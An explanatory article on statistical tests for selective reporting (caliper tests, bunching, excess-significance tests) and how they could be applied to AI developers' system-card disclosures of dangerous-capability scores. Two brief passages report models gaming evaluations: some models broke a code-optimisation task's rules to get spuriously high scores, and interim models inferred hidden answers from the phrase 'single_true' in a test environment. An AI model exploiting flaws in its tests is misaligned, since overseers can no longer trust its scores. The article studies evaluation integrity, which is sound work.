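# Statistical tests for selective reporting in AI developers' evaluation disclosures

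## What system cards report and how selection could enter

Statistical tests for selective reporting are methods for judging, from published numbers, whether someone chose which results to publish based on how they came out. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics developed the tests for scientific journals, where striking findings have usually been more likely to be published than dull ones. AI developers are in a similar position to researchers who write for those journals, because they run most of the evaluations of their own models and decide which scores to publish.

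The scores appear mainly in system cards, which are documents that developers publish with their models to report capability and safety evaluations. Some companies call them model cards or model reports. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many measure skills that customers want, such as programming. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure abilities that could do great harm if misused, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

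Companies differ a good deal in what, when and where they report. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic had reported ten or more evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Claude 4 Opus, and DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Cards can also be late. Fortune (April 2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, eleven months after promising at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A result missing from a model card may still be public elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, covers severe risks in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

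California's SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack) now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a "large" developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The required summaries cover the assessments that the developer's own safety framework calls for, so the company has a lot of room to choose evaluations and decide how to present them.

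### What one entry contains

A typical entry gives the task, the number of questions and attempts, and the score, and some entries add a threshold. One entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers 45 programming problems, each likely to take a human engineer more than an hour, with a threshold of a 50% average pass rate over ten trials. An entry in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) can be as short as one table row, such as the one giving an answer rate of 0.08 on AgentHarm, a test of whether a model carries out harmful tasks.

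McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for such entries in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under this standard, developers would report the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and whether any threshold was in place before the run. Many entries lack these details.

An evaluation threshold is a score that a developer sets for one evaluation to mark where the result changes meaning. The two main types are rule-out and rule-in thresholds. A score below the rule-out threshold counts as showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and a score above the higher rule-in threshold counts as evidence that the model has it.

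Suppose a developer writes 100 questions about rescuing failed laboratory experiments. Biology students average 40% and specialists 75%, so the developer sets the rule-out threshold at 40% and the rule-in threshold at 80%. If a model scores 31%, below the student average, the developer concludes that it could not give specialist help. A score of 86% is real evidence that the model could. A score of 58% supports neither conclusion, so the developer has to look at other tests.

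Neither threshold decides the matter alone. When the Opus 4.5 card was published, Anthropic's policy was for its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to weigh all the evidence before declaring that a model had reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. A model can cross one kind of threshold without reaching the other. A later edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison lists a model that crossed an early-warning alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the capability level itself.

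Developers are also changing how they describe thresholds and verdicts. OpenAI bases many of what it calls "indicative thresholds" on human expert performance. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out". Some verdicts are now given only in words, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research. A statistical test needs a number and a threshold to compare it with, so these changes leave less to test.

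### Where selection can enter

Selective reporting means publishing a result, omitting it or choosing how to present it because of how it came out. Anthropic publishes none of the results from its nuclear-risk testing with the US Department of Energy because the information is sensitive. This omission is not selective reporting, because it applies whatever the scores are.

The simplest way to report selectively is to leave out evaluations. A developer might run twelve and publish only the nine that look good. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) covers the equivalent problem in machine-learning papers, where a researcher promoting a new algorithm picks which datasets to report. It contains a proof that false reporting becomes easier as the number of available datasets grows, and AI developers have many benchmarks to pick from. Developers explain some omissions. Anthropic dropped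 two variants of a code-optimisation task from the Opus 4.5 card because recent models were breaking the task's rules and getting spuriously high scores. It left the image benchmark MMMU-Pro out of the Mythos Preview card because many of the test images had turned up in training data, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of that card by hugobowne. Readers can assess reasons like these, but they have nothing to assess when a developer omits an evaluation without saying so.

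Developers can also select among runs or model versions. They test many snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and AI models give different answers on different attempts. Running an evaluation k times, or on k versions, and reporting the highest score is called maximum-of-k reporting. If a model has an even chance of passing a threshold on any one run, the chance that its best score over five independent runs passes is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks of general capability, but they raise the same practice in safety testing only as a future possibility.

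The choice of metric may matter just as much. The same runs can yield an average, a best score or the share of problems solved at least once in five tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of the unwritten know-how that laboratory work requires, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra refused to answer many of the questions. It scored 63.33% if refusals count as failures, and 90% if they count as successes because the model may have known the answers. OpenAI printed both figures and relied on the higher one, as it had in earlier cards. If it had printed only one, readers could not have known that passing the threshold depended on how refusals were counted.

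Rerunning an evaluation only after an unwelcome result is harder to recognise, because each rerun can be reasonable on its own. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nineteen days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Correcting such an error is right, but a team that looks for errors only when a score disappoints will leave errors that inflate other scores uncorrected.

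Finally, a developer can change the threshold, so McCaslin and colleagues ask for thresholds to be fixed before the run. Anthropic registered thresholds in advance for a trial of whether Opus 4.5 helped biologists plan the reconstruction of a virus, though it said it might update them later. OpenAI expects to change the thresholds on its newest biology tests as it learns more. Google DeepMind (2025) has publicly revised the capability levels in its safety framework, sharpening the definitions in September 2025 and adding a tier the following April. Such changes are normal in a young field, but they become selection when someone already knows the score and chooses the threshold to suit it.

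### Which side of the threshold is favourable

Developers want high scores on product benchmarks, but for dangerous-capability evaluations the incentive usually runs the other way, because a high score can bring burdensome obligations. When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, it encrypted the model's saved copies, monitored all of its tool use and paused internal work that did not yet comply. A lower score would have spared OpenAI much of this, but it still declared that Astra had reached the level, so the incentive does not always decide the outcome. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what gets reported. Their survey of 20 evaluation reports scored how thoroughly each one described its evaluations, so it is not evidence that anyone acted on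 those incentives.

Developers can also get a low score easily, because a model's performance depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out its ability with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model could do. A model will appear weaker if the team puts little effort into elicitation or tests only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests. By contrast, in its biological evaluations, Anthropic includes versions without the refusal training, rewrites prompts after studying failures, and reports the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

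The same procedure can therefore be flattering in one part of a system card and cautious in another. Reporting the best of several runs makes a model look better on a programming benchmark but more dangerous on a test of virology knowledge, where a self-serving developer would report the worst run.

Anyone testing for selective reporting has to state, for each evaluation, which side of the threshold is favourable. Otherwise, if a developer nudged its product scores above their thresholds and its danger scores below theirs, the two distortions could cancel in a combined count. A higher score on a danger evaluation can also indicate less danger. In one of OpenAI's biology evaluations, the model predicts how a virus will mutate and the score measures its error, so a score above the threshold is reassuring.

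### The basic statistics, on 45 questions

Suppose a model answers 45 questions, each marked right or wrong, and the threshold is 50%. It gets 27 right, which is 60%. That score is above the threshold, but the model could have reached it by luck.

The answer depends on the model's true success rate, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar questions. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption being tested, is that this rate is exactly 50%, as if a coin flip decided whether each answer was right.

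The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a reported score. For a success rate p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 45, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/45), or about 7.5 percentage points. One question is worth 2.2 points, so chance could easily account for a model scoring one answer above or below the threshold.

A test statistic summarizes the result as one number that can be compared with what the null hypothesis predicts. It is usually the distance from the null value in standard errors. The model scored 10 points above the null value of 50%, and the standard error is 7.45 points, so the test statistic is 10 divided by 7.45, or about 1.3.

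The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Forty-five coin flips give 27 or more heads about 12% of the time, so the p-value is 0.12. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The model would have needed 29 right answers to meet that threshold.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. If the model's true success rate is 60%, which is above the threshold, it will get 29 or more questions right only about one time in three, so the test will usually miss the effect. With 450 questions, the power would be above 99%.

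Even a 100-question test leaves a wide margin of error. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score, a range of scores reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 74% to 89%.

Tests for selective reporting apply the same ideas to whole published results instead of individual questions. Their null hypothesis is that the results follow the honest distribution, which is the spread of reported results that would arise without selective reporting. The p-value is the probability that honest reporting would produce a pattern at least as lopsided as the published one, not the probability that the developer is honest. Power is the chance of detecting selective reporting when it is present, and it depends heavily on how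 many results the developer has published.

### Fabrication, contamination and intent

Every score in a selectively reported system card can be genuine, whereas fabrication means publishing numbers that no test produced. McCaslin and colleagues mention cases from other industries that range between the two. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years, which is closer to selective reporting.

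Contamination, or training on test questions, is a different problem from selective reporting. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has seen them before. The developer could then report every run faithfully and still give a false picture of how the model would handle new questions. Weak elicitation can also mislead, because it lowers the scores before anyone chooses which to report. A developer could publish all of them and still understate the danger.

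A statistical anomaly does not show intent. Some distortions are accidents of test design. In one protein-binding test, each set of five candidates contained exactly one right answer. This fact was meant to be hidden, but OpenAI found that interim versions of its model had inferred it from the phrase "single_true" in the test's software environment. When a set of scores looks improbable, the developer may have selected among its results, deliberately or through unexamined habits, the evaluations may have a flaw, or the analyst may have the wrong idea of what honest results would look like. The p-value does not show which explanation is correct.

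## The case for looking at thresholds: caliper tests and bunching

Suppose a model scores 41% on a dangerous-capability test with a rule-out threshold of 40%. Two fewer right answers out of 100 would have let the developer say the model lacks the capability, so the team has a motive to check the run for mistakes and perhaps repeat it. A team whose model scored 12% has no such motive because its score is already below the threshold, and a team whose model scored 85% has none because no ordinary rerun would bring that score under 40%. If developers select results to get past thresholds, most of the results they change or drop should be close to a threshold. The published scores should then include too many just on the favourable side and too few just on the other.

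An excess of results just past a threshold is usually called bunching, and the caliper test is the simplest way to check for it. *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* (Gerber and Malhotra, 2008) introduced the test to study political science journals, where authors wanted p-values below 0.05.

### The test step by step

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a test statistic of 1.96. Schneck, in *Examining publication bias*, a comparison of several tests by computer simulation, defines the procedure exactly:

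1. Choose a threshold, here 1.96, and drop the plus or minus sign from every test statistic.
2. Choose the width of a band around the threshold. Gerber and Malhotra used bands that extend 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the threshold's value in each direction.
3. Count the results in the upper half of the band and the results in the lower half. Ignore everything outside the band.
4. Compare the split with a fair coin. A one-sided binomial test gives the probability that the coin would come up heads at least as often as results fell in the upper half.

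In Replicability Index's *Publication Bias*, the lower half of a 10% band runs from 1.764 to 1.96 and the upper half from 1.96 to 2.156. If an analyst collects 500 test statistics from a journal and finds 60 in the band, 40 above the threshold and 20 below, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives 40 or more heads in 60 tosses. This is the sum of C(60, k)/2⁶⁰ for k from 40 to 60, where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tosses come up heads. The sum is about 0.007, so a journal without selective reporting would produce a split this lopsided about once in 150 tries. If the band held only 30 results with the same two-to-one split, the p-value would be 0.049.

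The test does not use the other 440 results. This wastes data, but it also makes the test suitable for a mixed collection of studies. The analyst needs only the test statistics and does not have to assume that studies of voting and studies of war measure the same thing. Likewise, an analyst of AI evaluations would not have to assume that a virology quiz and a hacking exercise measure the same thing.

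### Why selection at a threshold leaves a jump

The comparison with a coin makes sense only if honest results are about equally common just above the threshold and just below it. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, starts from a standard model of honest research in which each reported test statistic T is the sum of a true effect H, measured in standard errors, and a chance error Z:

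T = H + Z

The error follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Nobody knows how the true effects are distributed, and they could be very uneven. Half of them might be exactly zero and the other half exactly 3. The errors blur them all the same. How thickly the results lie at any point t is an average of bell curves, each centred on one of the true effects:

f(t) = E[φ(t − H)]

Here φ is the bell curve and E means the average over all the true effects. A bell curve has no breaks, so an average of bell curves has none either. Without selective reporting, results in a narrow enough band around the threshold therefore split almost evenly between the two sides, whatever the true effects are.

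Now suppose journals publish every result above 1.96 and half of those below it. Compared with honest reporting, the density of published results is unchanged just above the threshold and halved just below it, so published results in a narrow band around the threshold split two to one. If journals published a quarter of the results below the threshold, the split would be four to one. No distribution of true effects could produce this jump under honest reporting, so we can use the counts in the band to estimate how much a result's chance of publication depends on crossing the threshold, without estimating the true effects.

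Rerunning an analysis has a similar result. In Faridani's example, a researcher reports the first result if it is significant, and otherwise tries again and reports the larger of the two. If the true effect lies exactly on the threshold and the two attempts are independent, there will be three results just above the line for every two just below it. More attempts make the jump bigger. If a researcher studying an effect that is really zero makes up to eight attempts, stops at the first one above 1.96 and reports the last if none succeeds, results just above the threshold will be nearly nine times as common as results just below.

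The proof covers only selection that depends on whether a result crosses the threshold. A researcher who always reports the larger of two results, wherever they fall, produces no jump at the threshold. Critics of threshold tests start with this limitation.

### Jumps in academic journals

The jump is easy to see in Gerber and Malhotra's data. Healy (2006), in *Attractive Models*, described a histogram from their working paper on the *American Political Science Review*, with a tall bar just past the significance threshold and a very short one just before it. In the published study, which added the *American Journal of Political Science*, Gerber and Malhotra rejected the hypothesis of no publication bias at the 1 in 32 billion level.

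In *Publication Bias in Empirical Sociological Research*, Gerber and Malhotra (2008) also tested three sociology journals and rejected the same hypothesis at about 1 in 10 million, the odds of a little over 23 heads in a row. Exact odds like these deserve less weight than they seem to, because one article often reports several related estimates, which are not independent the way coin tosses are. Even so, the results would have to overlap a great deal for 1 in 32 billion to become an ordinary coincidence.

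The test does not identify who did the selecting. BITSS's *Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?*, a teaching summary of the political science study, lists four ways the same pattern can arise. Editors may reject insignificant results, authors may not submit them, researchers may collect more data when a result just misses significance, and they may try different models until one gives a significant result. A commenter on Healy's post noticed that the tall bar was not much taller than the next bar up the scale. The commenter took this as a sign that results below the threshold were missing, and doubted that authors had pushed them over it. Other commenters disagreed, but either practice would be selective reporting.

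Later work got further by comparing settings where the motive to select results was strong with settings where it was weak. *Foreword* (Ho, 2013) collected 3,709 test statistics from a journal of empirical legal studies and from the conference that feeds it. Both showed a jump at 1.96, with p-values of 0.010 for the journal and 0.014 for the conference. Reviews of only 20 of some 360 conference submissions mentioned statistical significance, so authors had probably done most of the selecting before review. Ho then separated the papers by type. Experiments and observational studies with a main hypothesis showed signs of a jump, though the evidence for experiments alone fell short of the usual 0.05 standard. Descriptive papers, whose authors had no particular result to defend, showed none, but few results from the journal's descriptive papers lay near the threshold, so a jump there could have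 gone undetected.

Auspurg, Hinz and Schneck (2014) also compared countries in *Ausmaß und Risikofaktoren des Publication Bias in der deutschen Soziologie*. They predicted less bias in Germany's two leading sociology journals than in the top American ones because the German journals accepted about a third of submissions and the *American Sociological Review* only 6% to 10%. They applied the caliper test to eleven years of articles and found bias in Germany, but less than in the United States.

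*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2018) compared research methods in economics, using 13,440 test statistics from 25 leading journals. Of these, 3,171 lay between 1.46 and 2.46, a band centred on the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The baseline was randomised trials, whose design leaves researchers relatively few choices once the data are in. Within the band, results from instrumental-variable studies were 6.6 to 9.3 percentage points more likely to be significant than results from trials. Instrumental-variable studies estimate the effect of a cause indirectly, through an outside factor that influences it, and involve many debatable choices. Comparing methods also makes the test less dependent on the assumption that honest results split evenly around the threshold, because any uneven split should be much the same for both methods. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that economists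 may use different methods for different kinds of question, but doubt that this could explain a difference confined to borderline results.

### Numbers that organisations report about themselves

An AI developer reporting on its own model is more like a company reporting its profits than an academic trying to publish. Accounting researchers were looking for bunching in profits a decade before Gerber and Malhotra. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, found that American companies reported surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had adjusted their accounts to show a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those heading for a small fall in profits had adjusted them to show a rise.

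Burgstahler and Dichev compared the number of companies in each narrow range of earnings with the average of the two neighbouring ranges, so their test allowed for a sloping distribution and did not assume an even split. They divided earnings by market value to compare companies of different sizes. In 2005, Durtschi and Easton made the serious objection that this scaling, together with the way researchers chose their samples, could itself produce much of the gap at zero. Anyone who puts scores from different AI evaluations on a common scale runs a similar risk.

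The closest precedent for dangerous-capability scores is air pollution reporting in China, where the organisation being assessed also took its own measurements and wanted a low number. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if a city's pollution index was no higher than 100, and the number of such days affected how the government rated local officials. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the daily figures that cities reported from 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, the reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, had a discontinuity at the cut-off. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when manipulation would have been hardest to notice. The discontinuity was detectable from the reported figures alone, but establishing the actual pollution level on any given day required separate measurements.

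The evidence from drug trials is more mixed. *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results across Phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) studied the main outcomes that sponsors had posted on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. It found no general pile-up of barely significant results. But in phase III, the large trials that normally come last before a drug's approval, the number of results from smaller companies jumped just past the 5% significance threshold. Large companies also had a higher share of significant results in phase III than in phase II, almost entirely because they had dropped drugs that did badly in phase II. An analyst who only counted significant results, without tracing drugs from one phase to the next, could have mistaken this sensible business decision for selective reporting.

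These tests do not detect distortion in every large collection of results. Faridani applied several of them to 17,680 test statistics from 5,310 large medical trials in the Cochrane database, and none detected a significant distortion.

### The dispute over rounding

Researchers usually round the numbers they publish, and rounding can produce bunching even in honest results. If a published effect is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01, dividing one by the other gives exactly 2, just above the 1.96 threshold. But before rounding, the effect could have been anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so test statistics from across the range of 1 to 5 can all end up at 2.

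In *Methods Matter*, a comment on the later journal version of the economics study, Kranz and Pütz simulated how rounding affects caliper tests. Their simulated field had no selective reporting, and exactly half of the results within 0.2 of the threshold were significant. After realistic rounding, the average share rose to 53.9%. Only about 10% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure of 50%, so an analyst who ignored rounding would usually have found selective reporting where there was none.

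Their remedy is to leave out results that are too coarsely rounded. They take the standard error's digits as a whole number s, so that 0.012 becomes 12. Rounding cannot have carried a test statistic z across a threshold τ if

s ≥ (1 + τ) / (2|z − τ|)

For a reported z of 2 and a threshold of 1.96, the right-hand side is 2.96/0.08, or 37. Dropping results with s below 37 removed the bias in the simulation but discarded a lot of data. When Kranz and Pütz applied the same cutoff to the real economics results, the confidence intervals grew by about 25% on average.

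Other economists, including Brodeur in earlier work, had kept all the results and filled in the missing digits at random. This also works when there is no selection, but when there is, the random digits move some results back across the threshold and blur the jump the analyst is looking for. In a simulated field where the true share of significant results near the threshold was 65%, random digits lowered the estimate to 63.2%, and only 67% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

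Brodeur and colleagues pointed out in a published reply that most of their original findings survived once rounding was taken into account. The exception was the finding they called their shakiest, the bunching at the 5% threshold in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time between a group that a policy affected and a group that it did not. These studies also had the largest share of results at exactly 2. At the 10% threshold, a test statistic of 1.65, the differences between methods remained after Kranz and Pütz removed the coarsely rounded results. Of the instrumental-variable results within 0.2 of that threshold, 58% were significant, compared with 53% for randomised trials.

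Rounding remains a problem for tests of this kind. Faridani reports that seven earlier tests found no selective reporting in the main results of the economics articles after random digits replaced those lost to rounding. But Faridani's own test found distortions for all four research methods and under four treatments of rounding. It measures how far the whole distribution of results is from the nearest one possible without selective reporting, so it depends less on which side of a threshold each result falls.

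### How wide to make the band

A narrow band around the threshold contains few results, but a wide one undermines the argument for an even split between the two sides. Without selective reporting, the distribution of results has no jumps, but it can slope, and the slope matters more as the band widens.

Suppose every study in a field has a true effect of 3 standard errors and every result is published. Most results will land near 3, so their density is still rising as it passes 1.96. About 53% of the results within 5% of 1.96 will be above it, rising to 55% within 10% and 60% within 20%. With enough studies, a caliper test would give strong evidence of bias where there was none. Replicability Index describes a simulation of unbiased studies, most of which were likely to detect the effects they tested for, in which the test gave a false alarm every time, even with fewer than 200 studies.

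A slope in the other direction can hide selection. The economics data illustrate this at the 1% significance threshold, a test statistic of 2.58. After Kranz and Pütz removed the coarsely rounded results, 46% of the remaining results within 0.05 of the threshold were above it, compared with 39% of those within 0.5. Large test statistics were rarer than moderate ones in this literature, so selection would have had to outweigh that decline before a test could detect an excess above the threshold.

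Schneck measured the trade-off in simulations. The 5% band kept to its stated error rate, giving false alarms in no more than 4.9% of simulated literatures under any of the conditions, while the 15% band gave them in up to 24%. But with only 100 studies, a modest true effect and half of the researchers inclined to withhold insignificant results, the 5% band detected the problem 22% of the time and the 15% band 56%. With 1,000 studies, the 5% band detected it 98% of the time, and widening the band brought no benefit.

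An analyst with thousands of results should use a narrow band. An analyst with fewer should probably try several widths, report the counts for all of them, and plot the whole distribution, as Replicability Index recommends, so that readers can see any slope. Choosing the width after seeing the counts would be selective reporting. It also helps to repeat the count at arbitrary values, such as 1.6 or 2.3 on a 5% test. A slope will produce lopsided splits there too, while selection to reach 1.96 should produce a jump at 1.96.

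### Adapting the test to system cards

On a system card, the suspicious excess of scores lies just below a rule-out threshold, as it did in the Chinese pollution figures. The analyst would start by listing every evaluation with a numerical score and threshold, and reversing the signs wherever the favourable side is above the threshold.

Next comes a common scale. A gap of three percentage points means much more on a test with 1,000 questions than on one with 50, so the natural measure is the distance from the threshold in standard errors:

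z = (score − threshold) / standard error

With 100 questions and a threshold of 40%, the standard error at the threshold is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A score of 38% is about 0.4 standard errors below the threshold, and a score of 31% is about 1.8 below.

On this scale the threshold is always zero, so Gerber and Malhotra's bands no longer work, because 10% of zero is zero, and the analyst has to set a fixed width instead. Their 10% band is about 0.2 standard errors wide on each side. In this example, that is less than one percentage point, or less than one question on a 100-question test. A band of one standard error on each side is more practical. It covers scores of 36% to 39% below the threshold and 40% to 44% above it. This gives four possible scores on one side and five on the other, because a score of exactly 40% does not fall below the threshold. Such an imbalance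 rarely arises with regression results. Extending the lower half to 35% makes the sides equal. It is best to settle such details before looking at any scores.

Rounding is easier to handle here than in economics. If a card gives the number of questions and the model answered each one once, the analyst can usually work out from the rounded score exactly how many it got right. This fails when the card reports an average over several attempts without saying how many there were.

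If 14 scores from various cards fell within the band and 11 were on the favourable side, the one-sided p-value would be 0.029. That figure is valid only if the scores are reasonably independent, and scores on system cards often are not. Two virology tests of the same model both depend on its knowledge, its refusals and the effort the team put into drawing out its abilities. In the earlier example of 40 results against 20, if the results had come in pairs that always fell on the same side, the analyst would in effect have had 20 against 10, and the p-value would have been 0.049 instead of 0.007. Ho dealt with a similar problem by giving each paper equal weight however many results it contained. Giving each model equal weight would address the problem here, but it would make the effective sample even smaller.

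Comparisons like those in the journal studies could partly make up for this weakness. If developers report selectively, bunching should be strongest at thresholds that trigger expensive safeguards and weaker at those that serve only as an early warning. Product benchmarks can be used to check for selection in the opposite direction, toward higher scores. They seldom have official thresholds, but a rival's published score can serve as one. A developer that selects results to win customers should have too many scores just above it.

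## The case for counting successes: excess-significance tests and p-curves

A caliper test uses only scores close to a threshold, and a single system card may contain hardly any. An alternative is to count all the results and test whether too many are favorable. A model that scores below the rule-out threshold on all ten of its biology evaluations may simply be weak at biology. But if it had a fair chance of exceeding each threshold, scoring below all ten suggests that the developer left out or redid some results.

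Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) turned this reasoning into the excess-significance test in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. They designed it for clinical trials, where a success is a statistically significant result and the chance of success is the trial's power.

### Expected and observed successes

The analyst starts by estimating the power of each study. Adding the powers together gives the number of significant results to expect. For M studies with powers π₁ to π_M, the expected number is

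E = π₁ + π₂ + … + π_M

If O studies were significant, the test statistic is

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(M − E)

The left-hand term compares the surplus of successes with the number of successes expected, and the right-hand term compares the shortfall of failures with the number of failures expected. If reporting is honest and there are a reasonable number of studies, A exceeds 2.7 about one time in ten. That false-positive rate is a common standard for tests of publication bias.

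This approximation is poor for small sets. *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (Francis, 2013) describes an exact version, which adds the probabilities of every combination of outcomes with at least O successes. If all the studies succeeded, there is only one such combination, and its probability is the product of the powers. *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test* (Simonsohn, 2014) gives the example of five studies with 50% power each, for which the probability is 0.5⁵, or 0.031.

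On a system card, a success would be a score on the favourable side of its threshold. Suppose a card reports ten independent rule-out evaluations, each with a 70% chance of scoring below its threshold, and all ten did. The expected number of successes is 7, so A is 9/7 + 9/3, or 4.3. The exact probability is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so honest reporting would produce a perfect record about once in 35 cards. If one of the ten scores had been unfavourable, the probability of a record at least that good would have been 0.149, too high for the test to flag the card.

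Ioannidis and Trikalinos list unpublished studies, selective analysis and fabricated data as possible causes of an excess of significant results. They found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large collections of clinical trials. The test has low power when there are few studies, so they recommend applying it across many collections with features in common. The equivalent here would be to pool the biology evaluations from many system cards.

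### Where the probabilities would come from

The result depends heavily on the 70% figure, which is invented. At 80% per evaluation, the probability of a perfect record is 0.107, and at 90% it is 0.35. *Significance-chasing bias*, an earlier conference abstract on the test, deals with the same uncertainty in clinical trials by trying several plausible effect sizes. An analyst of system cards could likewise report the result for a range of probabilities.

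The best source is probably a third party's score for the same model on the same kind of test. Suppose a model answers 37% of an outside laboratory's 100 questions correctly, and the developer's threshold is 40%. If the model's true success rate is 37%, the developer's own 100-question run will come in below 40% about 70% of the time. Allowing for chance error in the outside score lowers that figure to about 64%. These calculations treat the two sets of questions as separate samples. If both teams used the same questions, their scores would differ less, and the chance of the developer's score falling below 40% would be higher. The outside laboratory may also have put less effort into elicitation, or had access only to a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests.

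The previous model's scores are easier to find, but the new model is usually more capable. An analyst who ignores the improvement will overestimate the new model's chance of staying below a rule-out threshold, and so may miss selective reporting. On product benchmarks, the same mistake will make real progress look like a suspicious run of successes.

Estimating the effect size from the published scores themselves, as researchers usually do with journal articles, can make the test less likely to flag a set of results. Francis simulated 1,000 sets of ten honestly reported experiments, each with about 50% power, and flagged any set whose successes had a probability of 0.1 or less. The test flagged 55 sets when it used the true effect size, but only five when it used an effect size estimated from each set's own results. A set with unusually many successes also tends to have large estimated effects,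 which make the successes look less surprising.

Selection makes this worse. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold on every evaluation, so each score has an even chance of falling below it, and the developer publishes ten scores, all chosen because they fell below. Without selection, the probability that all ten would fall below is about 0.001. But if the analyst estimates each chance from how far the published score is below its threshold, the estimates will average 75%, and the calculated probability will typically be about 0.05.

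With many results, the error can go the other way. If a model has a 95% chance of a favourable score on each of 100 evaluations, estimates based on the individual scores will average only about 88%, because a lucky score can raise an estimate by at most five points, while an unlucky one can lower it much further. The analyst will expect 88 successes, see about 95 and suspect an honest developer. Francis acknowledges that large, honest sets can fail the test when the analyst estimates power separately for each experiment. Pooling the estimates avoids this, but it assumes that all the studies share one effect size, which a virology quiz and a hacking exercise clearly do not. Replication Index's *The replicability index is the most powerful tool to detect publication bias* (2020) identifies this assumption as a weakness of the test.

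One of Francis's own cases shows how uncertain the estimated probability can be. Piff and colleagues had published seven experiments linking social class to unethical behaviour. When Francis questioned them, they recalculated the probability and got about one in 100 million with every effect at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, and 0.88 with every effect at the top. Francis objected that seven independent effects would almost never all be at the same extreme, and put the 95% interval for the probability at 0.00006 to 0.107, with a best estimate of 0.02. His correction is fair, but even the narrower interval ranges from overwhelming evidence to very little.

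### When evaluations rise and fall together

Multiplying the chances assumes that the evaluations are independent, which those on a system card often are not. Suppose that if the elicitation team does its job well, each evaluation has a 50% chance of landing below its threshold, and if it does the job badly, 90%. If good and bad work are equally likely, each evaluation still has a 70% chance overall and the expected number is still seven. But the probability of a perfect record is now

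(0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰)/2 = 0.175

This is six times the figure for independent evaluations, although the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.19.

The statistician Valen Johnson raised the same problem for journal articles in 2013. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) summarises his point that several tests on the same data may change the calculated probability slightly or make it worthless, and the analyst does not know which. For AI evaluations, an analyst could estimate the correlations from third-party scores by checking whether models that do well on one evaluation also do well on another. A cruder remedy is to count each capability area once. Ten evaluations might then become three areas, and with a 70% chance of success in each, the probability of succeeding in all three is 0.34. A perfect record across three areas would be remarkable only if the chance of success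 in each was below about 46%.

### The dispute over Gregory Francis

The excess-significance test became controversial when Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, used it to criticise individual papers. One was Daryl Bem's 2011 article on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, which reported significant results for nine of ten findings. Francis estimated the probability of that many significant results at 0.058 and recommended ignoring the data.

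Some of the criticised authors then disclosed unpublished results. Balcetis and Dunning, who had reported five experiments suggesting that people see desirable objects as closer, revealed a sixth that had just missed significance. Galak and Meyvis, who had published eight findings, said they had five more, with smaller effects that were sometimes not significant. These admissions are weaker confirmation than they seem, because almost any accusation would have turned out to be right if nearly every psychologist had unpublished failures, as Francis's critics believed.

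For that reason, Simonsohn called the test's conclusion "pointless". He illustrated this with a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same experiment on attitudes to risk and 31 got a significant result. Given only those 31, the test returned a p-value of 0.03 and correctly indicated that some results were missing. But Simonsohn argued that everyone already knows researchers leave out failures, and that readers want to know whether the effect is real, which in this case it was. Francis replied that knowing a field is biased does not tell anyone which articles to doubt.

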